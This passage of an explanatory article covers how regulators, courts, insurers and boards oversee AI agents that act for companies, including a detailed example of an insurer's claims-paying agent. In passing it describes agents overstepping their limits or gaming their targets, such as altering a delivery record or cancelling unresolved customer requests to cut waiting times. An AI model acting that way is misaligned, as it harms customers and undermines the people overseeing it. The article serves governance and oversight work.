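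Other defenders make a more modest case. The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of its work to reduce unnecessary burden. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use. Few people would object to light checks on software that summarises meetings. But banks themselves first sort their uses of AI into low and high risk, and a bank that thinks of its agent as a prediction service is likely to underrate its risk.

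Examiners can correct such a mistake only if banks have to listen to them. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The November framework gives examiners much better questions to ask about agents, but no more power to make banks answer them.

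In April, the OCC said the agencies would "in the near future" ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, CRA still described this request as planned. Schroeder's and Newsroom America's reports on the November framework don't mention it, so the agencies may well not have issued it yet.

State regulators have moved separately. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that seven weeks before the OCC's framework came out, the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many small ones that the April guidance mostly leaves out and that have the least power to get information from a large AI vendor.

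### Singapore starts from the agent

Other countries define models differently. According to CRA, Canada's bank regulator counts almost any algorithm that turns data into an output as a model, and the UK is also bringing AI into its rules for models. This approach helps by putting agents on a list that banks already keep. But a Canadian bank that validated its agent only in the usual way would miss the same things as an American bank.

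IMDA's voluntary framework begins with agents instead of extending rules for models. IMDA asks organisations of any kind to assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life, and help people use it responsibly.

For a company considering an agent that pays invoices, this means first deciding whether the job suits an agent, then giving it only the tools and data it needs. The company would choose when a person must approve an action and periodically check that this approval still works. IMDA's testing advice also goes beyond model validation to cover whether the agent finished the task, followed company policies and used its tools correctly. Such a test could catch an agent that paid the right amount after altering a delivery record.

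The advice is more practical than anything in the April guidance, but no examiner checks whether companies follow it. Singapore's banks also have their own supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore. CRA describes the authority's AI guidance as built on inventories, fairness, explainability and assessments of how much each use matters.

### The EU starts from the person affected

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its definition of an AI system covers both a machine-learning model that scores credit and an AI agent that makes payments. The definition refers to autonomy and influence on physical or virtual environments, as well as outputs such as predictions and decisions.

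The Act's heaviest duties depend on what a company uses the system for. It lists "high-risk" uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing their life and health insurance, and choosing whom to hire. Paying a supplier isn't on the list. The Act tries to protect people's safety and rights, and a company that pays the wrong supplier mostly hurts itself. The results can look strange next to the American approach:

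| | US guidance, April 2026 | OCC framework, November 2026 | Singapore's agent framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning credit score that a loan officer uses | Covered as a model | Less relevant | Not an agent | High-risk |
| Agent that pays suppliers | Outside | Relevant, probably in a high tier | Covered | Not high-risk |
| Agent that approves or refuses personal loans | Outside, except for any credit score it uses | Relevant, probably in a high tier | Covered | High-risk |

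These are readings of the rules, and no regulator has confirmed them.

For a high-risk system, most of the obligations fall on the provider, usually the company that developed it. The provider has to manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure. Overriding an output works well for a credit score, but the stop button is more useful for a system that acts, because reversing a decision in the software doesn't undo what has already happened outside it.

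The Act calls a company that uses an AI system a deployer. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the system. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, suspend the system if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents. It must also tell people when it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Companies that break these rules can be fined. For a large company, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

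A deployer can also become a provider by accident. Suppose a manager at a European retailer tells a general office agent to read job applications and reject the weakest. Under Article 25, this instruction may change the system's purpose to a high-risk one, even if the manager thinks it is ordinary. If it does, the company takes on the provider's much heavier duties. The company wouldn't catch this with an approval form that covers only which software it is buying.

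The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026, gave companies more time to prepare. It postponed the duties for listed uses such as credit and hiring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. CRA notes that the Act also applies to US banks that serve customers in the EU. A bank that signs a three-year contract for a lending agent today will still be using the agent when the duties begin, so the contract should give the bank the agent's logs and a way to stop it.

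## What must directors do when software acts for the company?

Regulators mostly deal with the company, but shareholders can also sue its directors. For large American companies, they usually do so under Delaware law. About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, according to a guest post on The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability and insurance. Delaware has no special rules for boards whose companies use AI agents. Its courts apply a general duty of oversight, which is very hard to breach. A claim under that duty first requires some harm for which the company is responsible.

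### Who answers for the agent

A company can't blame an AI agent the way it might blame a rogue employee. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that judges often follow, uses "agent" only for a person or organisation that acts for someone else. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so if an insurer's software pays the wrong customer, the mistake is the insurer's own.

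Software can still make contracts. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody at either company knew about it. If a supplier's software proposes a 12% price rise and the manufacturer's paying agent accepts, the manufacturer may well owe the higher price, even if the finance director never meant the agent to negotiate prices.

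The Act's drafters had simpler programs in mind, such as websites that take orders, but their commentary left courts room to adapt if software became more autonomous. A court might release the manufacturer if the supplier knew the agent had made a mistake. In some circumstances, the Act lets a person undo a mistake they made while dealing with a company's software, but it gives the company no matching right to undo its software's mistakes.

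*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the small claim about a chatbot's wrong answer, extends the same thinking to what software tells customers. The tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had breached its duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and the customer had reasonably relied on the answer. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. But a printed leaflet with the same mistake would probably have led to the same result, so a director should assume that the company answers for what its agent says.

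The company may be able to recover some of the money from the vendor. Evans and colleagues advise boards to check that contracts with AI vendors contain clear liability terms, audit rights and a duty to announce changes.

### The duty of oversight

Whether directors have to pay out of their own pockets is a separate question, and the answer is nearly always no.

The modern duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to send it patients. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and agreed to pay roughly $260 million in fines and settlements. Before those agreements, shareholders had brought a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement of that suit in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure the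 company has a system that gives the board timely information about legal compliance and business performance. He left the design of the system to the directors.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a regional bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties over failures to meet its reporting obligations under anti-money-laundering law. Compliance Week reprinted the central passage of the ruling, which gives two ways for directors to breach the duty:

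- They "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, and so didn't learn of problems that needed their attention.

In both cases, directors are liable only if they knew they weren't doing their job. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit and said the shareholders were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

Bad faith is much harder to prove than carelessness. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and after some thought, even a foolish one. Delaware also lets companies excuse their directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but they can't excuse disloyalty. *Stone* classed a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty, so directors who lose such a case could have to pay damages personally.

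Few shareholders get an oversight claim to trial. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, and it may have been the first oversight claim against a public company director to do so, according to Yehonatan Shiman on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog.

### What "mission critical" means

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, makes almost nothing but ice cream. In 2013, its managers received five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and in 2014 they received ten. Three people died in the outbreak that followed. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the board's minutes from this period recorded no discussion of listeria until February 2015, two days after the first recall. The only earlier mention of sanitation was a manager's remark that an outside audit "went well".

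The suit alleged that Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers had to report on it. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, that government inspectors visited, and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The court rejected this defense, observing that managers at every company tell the board something about operations, so if that were enough the duty would mean nothing. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell, so the board had to make some effort of its own to monitor it. The court let the suit continue without deciding whether the allegations were true.

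Shareholders still had to show bad faith after *Marchand*, but the ruling showed that a board's lack of effort would look worst when it involved the legal and safety risks at the centre of the business. Mondaq, a legal news site, describes a similar result from September 2025, when a Delaware judge let most of the oversight claims against former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent proceed. The claims concerned compliance with the Food and Drug Administration's rules, which the complaint described as central to the company.

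After two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued the board over its oversight. A judge let the suit proceed, and it ended in one of the largest settlements of its kind. Boeing then expanded its safety controls and its reporting to the board. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing plane over Portland because workers had removed its bolts and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 a judge dismissed the case. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, write that 95 pages of the complaint covered routine board reports. The judge saw those reports as evidence that the directors had been doing their job.

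Executives have the same duty within their own areas. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered claims that the company's head of human resources had ignored complaints of sexual harassment and had personally harassed employees. The judge ruled that officers must look for warning signs, deal with those in their own area and report upward. An officer who receives credible evidence that the company is breaking the law can't dismiss it as "not in my area". Shareholders still have to prove bad faith. Five weeks later, as Goodwin (2023) reports, the same judge dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors.

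This could matter a lot for agents, because companies often haven't settled who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. If a chief technology officer sees that the claims department's agent is breaking insurance law, the fact that the agent belongs to that department is no defence.

### An agent that pays claims

An insurer incorporated in Delaware might use an agent that reads customers' claims, checks them against their policies, and pays or refuses them without anyone reviewing the decision. Claims handling is probably mission critical in the *Marchand* sense, because it is the core of an insurer's business and state law regulates it closely. The manufacturer's payments for spare parts probably aren't, although a mistake there could cost just as much.

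| What happened | Likely result in Delaware | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| The board had no arrangement for hearing about claims handling, and the agent illegally refused thousands of claims | The suit goes ahead | Blue Bell |
| Directors received regular reports and acted on them, but an update still caused thousands of illegal refusals | Dismissed | Boeing, 2026 |
| Directors let the agent pay claims of up to $5,000, and it overpaid by millions | Dismissed as a business decision | Citigroup, 2009 |
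| The insurance regulator warned the board about illegal refusals, and the board did nothing for a year | The suit goes ahead | The McDonald's officer |

No Delaware court has applied these readings of the cases to an AI agent. The Citigroup directors won although the bank had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, because the shareholders didn't dispute that the bank had procedures for monitoring risk. Companies take risks to make money, and judges are reluctant to punish directors when a risk goes badly. But directors aren't free to break the law. If they knew that the refusals were illegal and let them continue to save money, shareholders could sue for a knowing violation of law, which Robert Rhee, also on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists as a separate form of bad faith.

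The case is harder when the board misunderstands what the agent does. Suppose the directors receive an accuracy figure every quarter and honestly believe that an employee makes the final decision on every claim, but the agent has been refusing claims by itself for a year. The directors would probably win, because they had a reporting system and an honest mistake isn't bad faith. Shareholders could answer that directors can't tell from an accuracy figure whether the insurer is treating claims legally, just as Blue Bell's directors couldn't tell from general briefings whether its food was safe. If the board had only that figure, the argument might be enough to prevent dismissal of the suit.

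The law does fairly little to make directors understand their AI agents. It penalises a board that doesn't try to find out about the company's most important legal risks, or that ignores what it learns. A board that tries but misunderstands is mostly safe until someone corrects it, for example in an audit report. After that, doing nothing is much riskier for the board.

Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar view with a different argument. Matera argues that AI doesn't change the legal standard but does change how directors prove their good faith, through minutes, validation records and evidence that they reviewed their reliance on a system. Directors may rely on executives and experts, but not blindly. Matera also notes that many companies now use AI to detect fraud, watch for security problems and filter internal complaints, so software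 affects which warnings reach the board. If that software misses something, the board hasn't ignored a warning, because it never got one. But signs that the software itself is failing, which can include a sudden fall in alerts, are warnings too.

Some law firms read the duty more broadly than the courts have. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* says that boards must consider AI risk across the whole company and that piecemeal oversight below board level isn't enough. This is sensible advice, but *Marchand* concerned a company's central compliance risks. A court is unlikely to find that directors acted in bad faith just because they never discussed a low-risk tool, such as software that books meeting rooms.

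### Suits over AI in 2026

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk. A month later, Law360's *Operational AI Washing* still reported no known final decision.

Shareholders have started to sue, though. The D&O Diary describes an April derivative suit against Adobe's directors and officers, and a later post covers a June suit against Microsoft's. Law360 reported two more, in *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* in August and *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* in November. All four grew out of copyright disputes, mainly over the use of other people's work to develop AI, and none is about an agent that did something it shouldn't have. But they show that shareholders' lawyers are ready to treat AI as a matter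 for the board, and an expensive failure by an agent at a listed company would probably lead to a suit within weeks.

*UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses* (Tozzi and Voreacos, 2026) describes a broader case at a company that does pay claims. UnitedHealth's investors accuse its directors of ignoring governance and oversight risks for years before failures that cost billions.

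### A lower bar in Australia

Australian directors have more reason to worry about ordinary carelessness. The Corporations Act requires them to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position, and the regulator ASIC can take them to court without proving bad faith. Evans and colleagues say this duty applies directly to the governance of AI agents, and that an Australian organisation will generally be liable for what its AI does, even if no person explicitly instructed it.

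The best-known warning is the Centro case of 2011. The directors of a shopping-centre group had approved accounts that classed well over A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and outside auditors had missed the error too. The court held that directors had to read and understand the accounts and couldn't leave this to others, but it didn't fine the non-executive directors.

The insurer's directors who believed that people made every decision would face more legal risk in Australia than in Delaware. ASIC could argue that a reasonable director would have asked whether the agent could refuse a claim. Australia's own business judgment rule protects directors only if they informed themselves as far as they reasonably thought necessary.

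### Insurance

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays for directors' legal defence and often for settlements. It is especially important in derivative suits, because Delaware generally doesn't let a company pay a settlement for its directors when the money is owed to the company itself. AI risk can reach these policies indirectly. The D&O Diary notes that D&O insurance wouldn't normally cover a copyright claim against Microsoft, but might cover a suit accusing Microsoft's directors of breaching their duties over the same conduct.

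Some insurers want to avoid covering AI-related claims. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including directors and officers (D&O) insurance. It excludes claims that arise from any use of AI and claims about inadequate AI policies or training. Under that wording, directors might have no cover if they were sued for failing to oversee the claims agent.

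Since January, insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so the exclusion could leave a company without cover if its agent orders the wrong part for a machine that then injures someone. The exclusion matters less for payments, because general liability insurance usually didn't cover a payment to the wrong supplier anyway. Crime insurance covers theft and some kinds of fraud, and an agent's mistake is neither. The most ordinary loss from an agent that makes payments may therefore be uninsured.

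Sharma thinks most boards are probably "materially underinsured" against losses caused by agents, but gives no figures. A board can check its own coverage by asking its broker which policy, if any, would pay if an agent sent $1 million to the wrong accounts.

### Oversight that fits delegated authority

Boards already decide how much authority to give people. A typical schedule of authority lets a department head sign contracts up to one sum and the chief executive up to a larger one. An AI agent that pays claims can go on the same schedule, with a few additions.

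The insurer needs a list of its agents, with one named person responsible for each. According to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), the list should cover AI that the company builds, AI inside software it buys, and AI tools that employees use. Sharma worries most about agents that staff have built without telling anyone. Departments may not know what they have, so searching the company's payment and records systems for every software account that can make changes, then finding out who uses each one, might work better than asking them.

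Evans and colleagues suggest classifying each agent by its function, how predictable it is, where it operates, what it can access and how independently it acts. The company should classify it again when any of these changes materially. If the claims agent gains access to medical records, for example, it needs a new review even if its job stays the same.

The next step is to limit the agent's access to money and data. The board decides how large a loss it can accept, and managers set the detailed limits. For example, the board might accept a loss of up to $300,000 from a single fault in the claims agent. If managers think they would notice a fault within four hours, they can cap the agent's payouts at $75,000 an hour. They can then set a limit of, say, $2,000 per claim, and let the agent open only the file of the customer whose claim it is handling.

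Some actions should stay with people, and for an insurer the obvious one is refusing a claim. The insurer will eventually find most overpayments in its own accounts, but a sick customer who is wrongly refused may give up without challenging the decision. Evans and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told to cut waiting times and starts cancelling unresolved customer requests. A claims agent told to clear a backlog could do something similar. Reserving refusals for employees only helps if they have time to read the file, because people who approve hundreds of requests soon stop checking them.

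The company should also decide in advance which events will make it stop the agent, such as the agent reaching its hourly cap or complaints doubling in a week. The employee on duty should be able to stop it without asking anyone. Knight Capital's staff had no such procedure when their router failed. Restarting the agent should require approval from someone outside the claims department, because that department has a backlog and therefore a reason to hurry.

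Stopping the agent is much easier if the insurer can manage without it. Once a quarter, staff could handle a full day's claims by hand, which would show how fast a backlog grows.

Finally, the board needs to hear about incidents from people who don't run the agent. Blue Bell's managers told the board about a good audit but not about the bad test results. The insurer's complaints team and internal auditors could report directly to a board committee, which could compare their figures with those from the claims department. If the insurer uses AI to sort complaints, it should use a different model from the one that handles claims.

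### Two board reports

Suppose the insurer also has a model that scores claims for fraud. Its board could receive these two reports for the same quarter. The figures are invented.

| | Fraud score | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it may do | Score claims for investigators | Pay claims of up to $2,000, but not refuse any |
| Who answers for it | Head of fraud investigation | Chief claims officer |
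| Work done | Scored 52,000 claims | Paid 41,000 claims worth $19 million, passed 11,000 to staff |
| Quality | Of 1,000 claims scored at 20% risk, 212 were fraudulent | Internal audit found 9 wrong payments in a random 1,000 |
| Fairness | Error rates similar across age groups | Older customers' claims go to staff more often and take longer |
| Largest loss before someone stops it | Investigators decide, so not estimated | $300,000 |
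| Blocked or reversed | Not applicable | Payment system blocked 140 payments, staff reversed 96 |
| Changes | Retrained in May | Vendor replaced the model on June 3, after the insurer repeated its tests |
| Working without it | Investigators choose claims themselves | In a one-day test, staff finished 70% of the day's claims |
| Complaints | None | 61, up from 38 |
| Decision for the board | None | Whether to raise the limit to $5,000 per claim |

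The first report is adequate for a prediction service, but the second lets a director notice problems that an accuracy figure wouldn't show. Nine wrong payments in 1,000 suggest about 370 for the quarter, but staff reversed only 96, so the insurer probably hasn't found most of them. Complaints have risen by more than half, and the delays for older customers may be one reason. A director who read this carefully would probably want explanations before agreeing to the higher limit.

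Few boards seem to get good information about AI. PwC found that only 18% of directors rated the information they receive linking AI's results, risks and business performance as good or excellent, and 25% gave that rating to information on AI spending and returns.

PwC's sample measures include the share of AI uses that the company has sorted by risk, the share of high-risk systems that passed their tests, and the number of serious incidents that reached senior leaders. These would help less than they might, because an insurer could score perfectly on the first two without its board learning that an agent can refuse claims, or how much the agent can spend in an afternoon.

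### Where the published advice conflicts

Boards can find plenty of advice on AI agents, most of it from firms that sell consulting, audits or legal services. Sharma's article appeared on the World Economic Forum's website but gives only the author's views.

KPMG's *Agentic AI* comes closest to addressing the problem. KPMG tells boards to move from monitoring technology to governing *delegated authority*, and asks how a company can keep its financial controls auditable when AI carries out transactions. DeLoach (2025), in *What Boards & Executives Need to Know (and Ask) About Agentic AI*, gives directors eleven sets of questions about strategy, talent, data and accountability, but none covers what an agent can do without approval. DeLoach, who works for Protiviti, does make the useful point, seldom volunteered by vendors, that ordinary automation is probably a better choice than an agent for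 a task such as reconciling transactions, where the exact steps matter.

PwC wants the full board to oversee AI strategy and each committee to oversee the parts in its area, such as the audit committee looking at AI in risk management and financial reporting. Some companies give the lead to a technology committee, but only 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 15% in 2021. Dividing the work this way makes sense for AI in general but is riskier for a single powerful agent, because the audit committee may assume that the technology committee is watching it. *Marchand* doesn't require a special committee, though the lack of one counted against Blue Bell. The insurer's full board could approve the limit on losses and give one committee, probably audit or risk, the quarterly report on the claims agent.

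The sources mostly agree that a board doesn't need an AI specialist. PwC says every director needs some fluency in AI, but it treats a specialist as one option, depending on the business. Evans and colleagues say boards need not master the technical mechanics, and Matera says the same about Delaware law. A specialist could help a board challenge a vendor's claims, but the other directors might then leave the subject to that one person. Most of the questions that arise from the sample report are about payments and complaints, and an experienced finance director could ask them.

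PwC and Sharma disagree more sharply about speed. PwC tells boards to challenge management on whether it is moving boldly and fast enough, and says that oversight of risk should help the company move faster. Sharma wants boards to slow agents down deliberately by requiring a person to authorise certain actions, and to accept the delay. Many chief executives told BCG that their boards were already in a hurry, and for such boards PwC's advice seems ill-timed. Sharma's pauses would be wasted on small, reversible tasks, but they are justified for decisions such as refusing a claim.

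Sharma also suggests an exercise boards could try immediately. Managers pick one important decision an agent made and defend it as if a court had demanded an explanation. If they can't trace the decision back to the company's instructions, Sharma says, the agent shouldn't be running.

There is very little evidence that any of this advice works. PwC reports that S&P 500 companies that spent more than 0.5% of revenue on AI beat their sector's median shareholder return by 21%, while those that spent less fell 2% short. But this compares spending, not oversight, and successful companies have more to spend. Nobody seems to have tested whether companies with an inventory of agents, or a better board report, lose less money.

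Boeing's experience is a warning not to expect too much from board reports. After the crashes, its board received far more information about safety, but the panel still blew out. The extra reporting may have prevented other accidents, though nobody can know how many, and it clearly helped the directors in court. A board that copies the sample report mainly to protect itself could likewise end up with good records and an agent that still makes expensive mistakes.

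### Shouldn't boards leave this to managers?

Directors can reasonably object that this draws them into operations. They meet a few times a year and employ executives to run the company. If they set payment limits for individual agents, they will probably choose badly, and the executives will feel less responsible for the results.

Delaware law supports this view up to a point. The *Caremark* judge wrote that directors can't be expected to have detailed information about every part of the business, and the state's Supreme Court repeated this in *Marchand*. Too much detail also creates practical problems. The law firm Akerman describes board records as both the shareholders' main weapon and the company's main shield. Boeing's shareholders found dozens of supposed warnings in the board's papers, some of them unrelated to the missing bolts. Directors can also overlook important information when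 they receive hundreds of pages.

But deciding how much power to hand over is the board's job. If the insurer gave a new manager authority to pay out $19 million a quarter without a second signature, the audit committee would expect to hear about it, and it should expect the same for an agent. The committee doesn't need to know how the agent reads a hospital bill, and it shouldn't review individual claims unless something has gone badly wrong.

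To keep the work manageable, the board could ask to see only agents that could cost the company more than a set sum before someone stops them, or that could deny people something the law entitles them to. At most companies this would probably be a short list, and managers could deal with the other agents.
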